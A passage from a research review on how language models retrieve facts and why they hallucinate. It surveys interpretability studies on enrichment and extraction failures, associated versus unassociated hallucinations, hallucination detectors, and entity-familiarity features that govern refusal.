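Mácha's remedy would not help with the mayor either. A database is about as close as possible to a set of discrete, independently editable propositions, and a database that lists Maria Lopes as mayor will keep listing her after she leaves office until someone updates the entry. Mácha would class this under the truth source problem, and he says that representing propositions is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding hallucinations. But the case shows that a system can represent a proposition perfectly well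 and still produce a false statement by the same process that produces true ones.

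## How a model retrieves a fact, and the steps at which retrieval fails

To find out whether false answers come from the same process as true ones, we first need to know how a model produces a true one. Most of the evidence comes from short prompts that name a subject and a relation and stop just before the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They studied GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, on about 1,200 prompts each, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

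### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

In the first step, the early MLP layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token, here "Music". Researchers can see this roughly with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state straight through the model's final matrix to show which tokens the model would favour if the computation stopped there. For the subject "Iron Man", GPT-2's hidden state favoured tokens such as Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark.

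Geva and colleagues measured this enrichment by counting how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2, setting the outputs of the early MLP layers to zero cut the share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent.

Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then use it to extract the right attribute from the subject's enriched representation. Experiments that blocked attention between positions revealed this order. Blocking the last position's attention to the relation words had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking its attention to the subject. The first cut the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, and the second by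 up to 60 percent.

The model therefore moves the subject's information and extracts the attribute largely in one operation. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position ranked the final answer above every other token, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The attention heads were also selecting the answer, not just copying the top-ranked token from the subject's hidden state, since the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average.

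Extraction depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention heads early, barely enriched versions of the subject, extraction fell by up to 50 percent. A fault in the early layers can therefore show up as a failure in the later ones. The logit lens is only approximate, however, especially in early layers, and in nearly a third of prompts the heads did not visibly extract the answer. The study also used only prompts that were answered correctly, so it does not show what happens when a model gets one wrong.

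### What "recall" means here

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives a definition that suits this kind of retrieval. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, we can write the output as

output = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …,

where *x*₁ is how active the first input feature is and *w*₁ is the vector of weights stored for it. If the feature for Michael Jordan is active, the sum includes a large multiple of its stored vector, which might in turn activate features for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Beckmann calls this feature recall. The contrast is with feature combination, in which many inputs jointly produce one output, as when a vision model detects a circle from several edges.

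The stored association can be false and still fit the definition. Beckmann notes that a model forms these connections in training and that they "can be wrong". A model that repeats a popular misconception can therefore also be using feature recall.

Beckmann acknowledges a weakness in the definition, which is that any such multiplication can be read mathematically as either recall or combination. Beckmann suggests checking whether a single input feature supplies most of the weight behind an output to tell them apart, but leaves that test to future experiments.

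### Many routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that retrieval is spread across layers in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The three-step account could suggest instead that each fact is stored in one particular layer. They used 2,000 prompts per model, again all answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which continues with "German".

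They first looked for the point at which the model finishes processing the name. They copied the name's representation from one layer into every higher layer and checked whether the model still produced the answer. The earliest layer at which it did averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. This agrees with the earlier finding that enrichment finishes fairly early.

They then tested which of the layers up to that point the model needed. They passed Merkel's representation through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the skipped layers. In one search, the representation could jump from the input to layer 4 and then to layer 8, but a first jump to layer 5 made the model answer "English".

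The shortest working paths Hochman and colleagues found averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the input embedding as a step. Of these paths, 33.1 percent in Llama and 78.6 percent in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When they let the search run into deeper layers, they found a second working path for 80.1 percent of Llama's facts and 82.7 percent of Qwen's. For about a third of prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

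The steps also overlap. In one test, the researchers kept Merkel's finished representation in the higher layers but replaced everything before it with material about the other person. Llama gave the right answer in only about 56 percent of cases, and Qwen in 44 percent. In the rest, the later computation apparently depended on information that had left the name's position before enrichment was complete.

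These results show what the models can do under intervention. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the deeper backup paths play any part in an ordinary run. Their search added layers one at a time and did not try every combination, so it could have missed other paths. Models also differ in which components they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-based models, whereas Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention.

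Two correct answers from one model may rely on different layers, and nobody would say that one of them comes from a separate mechanism. We therefore have to identify "the same process" by what its steps do, rather than by which layers perform them. Using unusual layers does not by itself make a hallucination a different kind of event.

### When a step fails

A student doing long division may forget to carry a digit and get the wrong answer. The student was still doing long division, and if someone corrects the slip, the remaining steps lead to the right answer. Another student may give up and write down a plausible number, which is a different process with no slip to correct.

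We can look for the same difference in a model. If restoring the output of one step leads the rest of the computation to the right answer, the error was probably a failure within the recall process, unless the patch overrode a fault elsewhere. Evidence for a separate mechanism could include a component that is active only when the model is wrong, or an answer that doesn't depend on the subject.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused the first kind of failure by putting irrelevant text before factual prompts, such as "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". The added sentence lowered the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1, even though it contains no rival answer. Across five open models, irrelevant text left the researchers' measure of subject enrichment effectively unchanged. They then replaced the middle-layer attention outputs at the last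 position with those from a run without the extra text, which recovered 41 to 90 percent of the lost support for the right answer.

Stopping those heads from reading the irrelevant text directly had almost no effect. In the heads that Kukreja and colleagues linked most closely to the loss, support for the right answer fell mainly because the question itself contributed less. So the model still had the information about Germany but made weaker use of it at a later step. We don't need a hallucination mechanism to explain this. The loss can also vary in size, and a small one may not change the answer.

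### Missing knowledge and failed selection

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the step that fails when models make errors without such interference. They tested Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted each model's most probable capitalised token as its answer, so the models could not abstain. Accuracy was about 50 percent for Llama-2 and about 25 percent for the other two.

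For each error, the researchers applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the true answer ranked in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that enrichment had worked but the attention heads had failed to select the answer, and they called the error an extraction hallucination. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment hallucination. Extraction hallucinations made up 77.9 percent of errors in Llama-2 and 69.8 percent in Pythia, but only 32.7 percent in GPT-J.

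To test this division causally, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the true answer. They then swapped individual activations between the original and noisy runs. MLP outputs in lower layers at the subject had the most influence on enrichment hallucinations, while attention outputs in upper layers at the last position had the most influence on extraction hallucinations. Noise failed to make the model prefer the true answer 86 percent of the time for enrichment hallucinations but only 45 percent of the time for extraction hallucinations. This difference makes sense if, in an extraction failure, the model has already retrieved the answer and only needs to select it.

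Yu and colleagues also report that models are less certain when enrichment fails. However, the average entropy they measured was slightly lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76). Higher entropy means that the next-token probabilities are more spread out, so the model is less certain.

They then tried to repair both steps by fine-tuning the models on questions the models had got wrong. The training rewarded MLP outputs that favoured the true answer and attention outputs that favoured it over the model's original wrong answer. On rephrased versions of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Llama-2 reached 47.6 percent, against 41.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5 percent of its previously correct answers, against 82.3 percent. Pythia and GPT-J improved by about 9 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same test.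 The gains show that these components are good places to intervene, but not that the original fault was there, because the training supplied the true answers and could have created associations the models previously lacked.

Yu and colleagues define both of their error types as breakdowns in a single recall process, although they describe them as distinct mechanisms. Finding two ways that process can fail doesn't show that there are two processes. The line between the types is also partly a matter of convention. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so an error counts as an extraction failure if the true answer's best rank is 320 and as an enrichment failure if it is 321.

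Extraction failures fit particularly well with the idea of one process failing at a step. The attention heads select a wrong answer, which tends to be more closely associated with the subject than the true one is. Enrichment failures are harder to classify. If a model retrieves almost nothing about a subject, its answer may be closer to the second student's plausible number. This depends on how much the wrong answer relies on the subject, which is also what separates associated from unassociated hallucinations.

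The share of errors that come from missing knowledge rather than failed access also seems to change as models grow. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, looking only at the models' answers. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the fact. For example, a model might complete a passage saying that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

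GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent of them without first writing out reasoning. Across the study, writing out reasoning let models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. When models could choose from a list of answers, they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones.

The standard for knowing a fact is strict, since a model must pass all four questions. A surrounding passage may also help a model infer a fact instead of retrieving it, although Calderon and colleagues selected facts they judged hard to guess. Still, the results suggest that most errors large models make on well-documented facts aren't due to missing knowledge. A model can have the fact in its parameters and fail to retrieve it when asked. We can't tell from these tests what produces the wrong answer.

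### Right and wrong answers about the same fact

The cleanest comparison would look inside the model when it answers correctly about a fact and when it doesn't answer correctly about the same fact. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* by writing up to four phrasings for each type of question. Llama-2-7B-chat completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

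The researchers used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank at the last position in each layer. For each question type, they took the rate at the layer where the correct answer ranked first most often, then averaged these peak rates across question types. The average was 77.57 percent when the model answered correctly and 31.28 percent when it didn't. For ranking in the top five, the averages were 93.21 and 56.71 percent.

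In most wrong cases, the model seems never to have retrieved the correct answer, even though a differently worded prompt produced it. In others, the correct answer's score rose in the middle layers and then fell. Jiang and colleagues found that MLP layers near the end of the model lowered that score and raised the wrong output's score. Both patterns fit a recall process that fails, at retrieval in the first case and at the final choice of output in the second.

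Jiang and colleagues also found evidence of a more basic difference using a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer to make early hidden states easier to read. Correct answers typically emerged with a steep rise around layer 20 of 32. Wrong outputs were often visible much earlier, before the model seemed to have finished processing the question. They conclude that these outputs "bypass" the extraction step.

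This is the study's strongest evidence for a separate process, but it has another possible explanation. In the Barrow example, the wrong output begins with "not", which is a likely word after "It is" regardless of the subject. A trained lens could predict "not" early from the end of the prompt alone. The output would then depend little on Barrow, but it would still come from ordinary next-word prediction, which also contributes to correct answers.

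Jiang and colleagues sorted a sample of about 200 errors by hand, and only about half named a wrong entity. The others were irrelevant or, like the Barrow example, expressed uncertainty. An expression of uncertainty isn't a hallucination in this report's sense, and may depend on features that track whether the model recognises a name. Their detector used the lens curves to classify outputs as right or wrong with about 88 percent accuracy. This shows that an outside observer can often tell right outputs from wrong ones, but the detector may partly be separating names from phrases like "not clear".

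*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards, according to an exact-match test. In 77.3 percent of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90 percent of the lost answers. Any study that scores answers by matching words can therefore count problems of expression as failures to retrieve.

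### Retrieval and coordination

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared activity across a whole model in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, whereas the studies so far followed a single answer through a few components. The team used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into features, then grouped features that responded to similar inputs. In their main model, Gemma2-2B, this gave 270 groups, which they call parcels. Another language model named the parcels based on text that activated them, so a label such as "Fact-Retrieval Core" is an interpretation. Human annotators checked a sample of 60.

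Sun and colleagues compared true and false answers to direct factual questions (NQ-Open) and to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). On NQ-Open, several retrieval parcels were less active in false answers, but one, labelled "Real-Name and Role Retrieval", was more active. They also measured coupling, meaning how closely the activity of two parcels rose and fell together over the words of an answer. Some pairs of retrieval parcels were more weakly coupled in false answers. They conclude that retrieval was active but poorly coordinated.

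On TruthfulQA, some retrieval parcels were more active during false answers, and parcels associated with checking were less active. This is roughly what we'd expect if the model had retrieved a popular misconception and failed to reject it. Sun and colleagues conclude from the two patterns that hallucination arises in distinct ways.

These routes don't amount to a separate system for hallucinating. The parcel labelled "Country Identification" was more active in true answers on NQ-Open but in false answers on TruthfulQA, so its activity can't be a general sign or cause of error. This contrast is easier to explain if true and false answers use the same parts of the model in different proportions, depending on the question.

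The evidence for poor coordination is weaker than the summary suggests. Coupling is a correlation, so it doesn't show that one parcel influences another. The researchers also compared averages over true and false answers without matching them by question, so differences in subject matter could explain part of the result. The largest coupling difference they cite for NQ-Open is negative, which under their sign convention means stronger coupling in false answers, but they describe it as weakened.

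The interventions are more informative because they show that the parcels can affect whether an answer is right. Raising the activity of parcels that were underactive in false answers, while lowering that of overactive ones, improved accuracy on both sets of questions and on a medical set. A detector built from the same patterns had an average AUROC of 0.681 in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in the larger Gemma2-9B-IT. It needs the finished answer, so it can't show whether the difference in activity was already present when the model began to write.

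## Errors that use the recall process and errors that bypass it

When a model names the wrong father for someone, it may have retrieved that name from what it learned about the person, or written one it would have given almost anybody. Cheang and colleagues' experiment on this difference, first posted in October 2025, is the most direct test so far of whether hallucination and correct recall are the same process.

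Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that has learned this link may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which Cheang and colleagues treat as correct. It may also use the link to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong, since he was born in Honolulu. One association produces both answers. (The example contains a mistake of its own, because Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The experiments ask nothing about cities, so the mistake doesn't affect them.)

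For contrast, they describe a model that gives Portland as the birthplace of a woman called Brenda Johnston, although it has no information about her and so no association to draw on. They call the Obama error an associated hallucination and the Johnston error an unassociated one.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, an open database, and turned them into prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They used four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They left out citizenship because a model can often guess it from a name. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B each completed 12,293 prompts with greedy decoding. A program compared the answers with Wikidata, and another language model judged the unclear cases.

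For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*).

Here *P* and *Q* are the probabilities without and with the block, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one name and the block moves that probability elsewhere, the divergence is close to its maximum. If the model spreads its probability over common first names and still does so without access to the subject, the divergence is close to zero.

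The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The figures for Mistral were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. About one in six of Llama's errors and one in seven of Mistral's were associated.

The proportion of errors that were associated hallucinations depended heavily on how well known the person was. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 5 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 1 percent were associated hallucinations and 94 percent were unassociated hallucinations. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1 percent of errors about obscure people but 29 percent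 of errors about famous ones. If users mostly ask about famous people, associated hallucinations matter more than the overall count suggests.

### What the hidden states have in common

Cheang and colleagues then disturbed the models at the three stages of recall: the hidden states at the name, the attention from the name to the last token, and the hidden states at the last token. Disturbing the same places strongly changed the output for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but the effects were much weaker for unassociated hallucinations.

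They also measured the length (norm) of the hidden-state vectors at the name, which tends to be greater for names that appeared often in training. In Llama, the vectors were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5 percent shorter in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. The name's contribution to the last token through attention was also large for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and smaller for unassociated hallucinations.

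In the early layers, the last-token states within each category were nearly alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues explain that information about a particular person moves each state in its own direction, and that without much of this information, the state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt.

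The silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how cleanly two groups separate. In Llama, it was 0.397 for correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but 0.002 for correct answers and associated hallucinations. Llama also concentrated its output probability on a few tokens for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but spread it over many candidates for unassociated ones.

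### Detection and refusal

To see whether hallucinations can be distinguished from correct answers, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states for 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one type, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tried signals that don't require access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
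|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal that works well on unassociated hallucinations works badly on associated ones. Mistral's last-token probe, for example, scored 0.92 on unassociated hallucinations but 0.63 on associated ones. Answer probability is no better than chance on associated hallucinations.

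A score of 0.69 has little practical use. At one setting, the last-token probe caught 60 percent of associated hallucinations but also flagged 32 percent of correct answers. In 100 questions about the most-viewed people, it would therefore flag about 8 of the 14 associated hallucinations and 17 of the 52 correct answers.

The refusal experiment tested whether the model itself can act on the difference. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82 percent of those that had originally produced an unassociated hallucination. It refused prompts that had produced an associated hallucination about as often as prompts it had answered correctly, 28 percent and 29.5 percent of the time.

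When trained on associated hallucinations instead, the model refused only 33 percent of new associated cases and 23.5 percent of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues infer that associated hallucinations are too varied to share a pattern the model could learn to recognise. The fine-tuning made only one pass over 2,000 examples, so heavier training might do better.

### How much the labels build in

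Some of these findings follow from how Cheang and colleagues chose the groups. They identified associated hallucinations by the effect of blocking attention from the name, so blocking it naturally affects those answers strongly. They acknowledge this and cite their other interventions, on the name's hidden states and on the last token, as independent support.

That reply is only partly convincing. Information about the subject reaches the answer mainly through attention, so damaging the name's hidden states largely tests the same route again. The output probabilities aren't independent evidence either. When a model assigns a high probability to one name, blocking its access to the subject can change the output more, so a high threshold for that change tends to select confident errors. The vector lengths and page views are better evidence, since neither involves measuring a change in the output.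 They indicate that associated hallucinations mostly concern people the model learned a good deal about, though that alone doesn't prove that the process is the same as correct recall.

The threshold may even explain the 0.69. Every associated hallucination depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, by definition. Suppose half the correct answers fall below the threshold and the rest are distributed like the associated hallucinations. A detector that measured only dependence on the subject would always rank an associated hallucination above a correct answer from below the threshold, and would do so half the time for one from above it. Its AUROC would be

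½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75,

although it measured nothing about truth. To remove this effect, one could compare associated hallucinations only with correct answers above the same threshold, but Cheang and colleagues didn't split the correct answers.

A probe can also score above 0.5 by recognising difficult questions. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the failure rate of five other models on a question predicted a model's failure with a score of 0.86 to 0.93, while a probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.58 to 0.72. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes on generated answers. However, a probe's score is only a lower limit on what the hidden states contain, and more data or a better probe might raise it.

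The consistency result is harder to attribute to the threshold. Strong dependence on the subject should make sampled answers more alike, yet associated hallucinations were somewhat less consistent than correct answers. The two probably differ a little on average, even if it is hard to tell from a single answer which kind it is.

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) originally described the hidden states of the two groups as "indistinguishable". The July 2026 revision says the states "largely overlap" and reflect "mainly" recall, a weaker claim that fits the data better.

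The blocking test could also mislabel some errors, because hiding a name removes any clue in the name itself as well as whatever the model knows about the person. A model that has never encountered a certain Kim Min-jun may still guess that his father has a Korean name, and would guess differently if it couldn't read "Kim Min-jun". If the guess is wrong, the test could label it an associated hallucination even though the model has stored nothing about him. Such cases are probably a minority here, since only 1 percent of answers about the least-viewed people counted as associated hallucinations.

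Both models are small by current standards, and the answer to every prompt is short, either a name or a date. Cheang and colleagues did not test long answers or models that reason before answering.

### Evidence from planted associations

Nobody seems to have repeated the split into associated and unassociated hallucinations on other models yet. But Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar conclusion by planting the associations themselves, so they didn't have to infer which errors came from associations. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small models on texts describing half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise they drew it at random.

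Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0. As ρ rose to 0.9, the detectors, including linear probes on hidden states and measures based on output probabilities, performed much worse. Wang and colleagues saw the same decline when they taught invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

They also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training texts. As the surname association got stronger, the models refused questions about other unknown people less often and recalled facts about known people less well. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

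This is better evidence of cause than the attention-blocking labels, because only ρ changed between conditions. But it concerns a slightly different kind of association, since the model links an attribute to a surname rather than to one person, as in the Obama and Chicago example.

Wang and colleagues also tested larger models on real questions. For each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they found the Wikipedia articles that mentioned either the things named in the question or those named in the model's usual answer, and calculated the share that mentioned both. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. Overlap is a rough measure, since true facts also tend to link things that appear together, but the result makes it less likely that the difficulty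 is limited to 8-billion-parameter models completing sentences about people's parents.

### Rival ways to divide the answers

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* is more optimistic about detecting hallucinations, based on 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its researchers trained probes to predict whether an answer was a hallucination, then stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question. They called a case question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. In answer-anchored cases, deleting the entire question hardly changed the prediction.

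Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects, much like the subject-dependent answers in Cheang and colleagues' data. For Llama-3-8B, ordinary probes scored 0.70 to 0.89 on four sets of questions, and a method that adjusted for the two pathways scored 0.79 to 0.94. Hidden states therefore carry a useful signal about errors in general. But these scores pool all hallucinations, so a probe could reach them by detecting the unassociated ones and missing most of the rest.

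The pathways also describe how a probe classifies an answer, which may differ from how the model produced it. For instance, a classification near the probe's threshold flips easily, so some cases may count as question-anchored only because they were borderline.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divide errors by behaviour instead. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If the model answered any version correctly, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If it answered none correctly and never expressed uncertainty, they called the error a confabulation. Correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions. Detection methods generally struggled with confabulations, although signals from inside the model were more informative than its output.

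This division doesn't match the one based on attention. "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace is a semantic illusion if some other wording produces "Honolulu" and a confabulation if none does, but it's an associated hallucination in both cases. So an error can use the recall process whether or not the model could have recalled the right answer. Kim and colleagues' test can also count a lucky guess as access to the knowledge, because one correct response is enough and a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right.

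Ruscio and Thompson examined how a wrong answer can win when the right one is available. They define the selection margin as

margin = logit of the correct token − logit of its strongest rival.

For Obama's birthplace, the rival to the correct token might be "Chicago". In a substantial fraction of failures, researchers could decode the correct token from the middle layers, where it scored above tokens from other answers to the same type of question, but it ended up scoring below the rival. They then raised the support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this moved the correct token to first place in a majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

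These failures differ internally from correct recall because the correct token ranks below another token. But Ruscio and Thompson had to know the correct token to look for it. Without that information, a detector can identify two candidates with some support, but not whether the leading one is right.

### Correct guesses and veridical hallucinations

True answers, like false ones, may or may not draw on stored associations with the subject, so there are four cases. The Portland examples assume that the model has no stored associations with Brenda Johnston.

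| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Draws on stored associations with the subject** | Correct recall: Obama was born in Honolulu | Associated hallucination: Obama was born in Chicago |
| **Does not draw on them** | Correct guess: Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, and she happened to be | Unassociated hallucination: Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, but she was born elsewhere |

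Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's hidden states depend more on whether it recalls or guesses an answer than on whether the answer is true. They can't confirm this for correct guesses, because they counted every true answer as recall. Correct guesses should have been rare, since they chose relations such as birth date, which a model is unlikely to guess for a person it knows nothing about. Still, some of the 5 percent of correct answers about the least-viewed people may have been guesses, and so may some of the correct answers that the model refused after training on unassociated hallucinations.

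Their threshold would not separate out the guesses either, because it is the average for correct answers. A large share of correct answers will normally fall below that average, no matter how well the model knows the facts. Questions about invented people would give a better baseline, because a model can't have stored anything about them.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used such a baseline. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it recalls a fact about her or because her name sounds Swedish. To separate these cases, they built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They treated an answer as steady if it appeared among the top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. Answers of the right type that were not steady counted as guesswork. Steady answers about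 invented people, prompted by a cue such as the sound of a name, counted as heuristics. Exact recall required a steady, correct answer about a well-known subject, with no such cue.

MLP layers in the middle of the network mattered for exact recall, as earlier work had found, while late MLP layers at the last token were critical for guesswork and heuristics. The guesswork set included both true and false answers, and answers about invented people are neither, so the internal traces reflected how the model produced an answer rather than whether it was true.

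Saynova and colleagues also checked 1,209 prompts, often used to study recall, that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised. Geva and colleagues drew on the same collection for their account of recall, so some of the correct answers they studied may have been guesses.

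A correct guess resembles a veridical hallucination, such as hallucinating an apple where there happens to be a real one. Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, but that fact played no part in the model's answer, which would still have been "Portland" if she had been born in Boston. An associated hallucination is closer to what philosophers call an illusion, in which someone sees a real object as having a quality it lacks, as when a white wall looks pink at sunset. The model has information about Obama but gives him the wrong birthplace.

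A lucky guess and an unlucky one can come from the same internal state, as with the two answers about the mayor. If surnames determine employers nine times in ten in Wang and colleagues' invented world, an answer based on the surname will usually be right, even about someone the model has never read about. Whether that person is an exception depends on a random draw, and neither the prompt nor the weights contain any information about its result.

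The model's wording doesn't help much in spotting errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined questions that leave out what they refer to, so a model has to guess it. The models hedged in 27.3 percent of their wrong answers and 16.4 percent of their right ones. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes an experiment close to the philosophers' case, using models that could look up evidence. The researchers paired each visible prompt with two hidden worlds, one in which a given answer was true and one in which it was false. In 21 of 64 cases, a model gave a definite answer without the evidence it needed. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident. The researchers' program could not distinguish the wrong answers from the accidentally right ones, so it requested the missing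 evidence for all 21. The model then corrected the ten wrong answers and kept the other eleven, which the evidence now supported.

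## How a model decides whether to answer

Developers train most chatbots to abstain when they can't retrieve a fact, so a chatbot that hallucinates has failed both to produce the true answer and to abstain. The failure to abstain may have its own mechanism. If so, some hallucinations differ from correct recall more in what causes the model to answer than in how it finds the answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

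Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. These labels are rough, since a model can correctly guess a fact about an entity it has never encountered.

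They then used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden state at each name's last token into features. For each feature they calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it,

and the reverse for features that favour unknown names. A score of 1 would mean that the feature is active for every known name and for no unknown one. To avoid picking a feature that works only for athletes, say, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. The best candidates were in the middle layers.

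In the smaller model, the known-entity feature is active on LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity feature is active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented film *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It also tends to be active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-entity feature to the hidden states, the model refused nearly every question. When they changed the weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction, it refused much less often. Adding the same feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

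Steering in the other direction was less effective. Adding the known-entity feature made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it otherwise declined to answer, but refusals across the 100 questions fell only slightly. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. All of these effects required strong steering, with added vectors about twice as long as the hidden states.

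The autoencoders were trained on the base models, the versions that Google had not yet trained to chat. Base models seldom refuse requests, so the familiarity signal probably arose for other reasons and chat training later connected it to refusals.

The signal also affects recall. Attention heads that extract facts about a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. So deciding whether to answer and finding an answer are only partly separate, because the same signal influences both.

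The known-entity feature has less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the feature shifted this only a little.

### A refusal that is on by default

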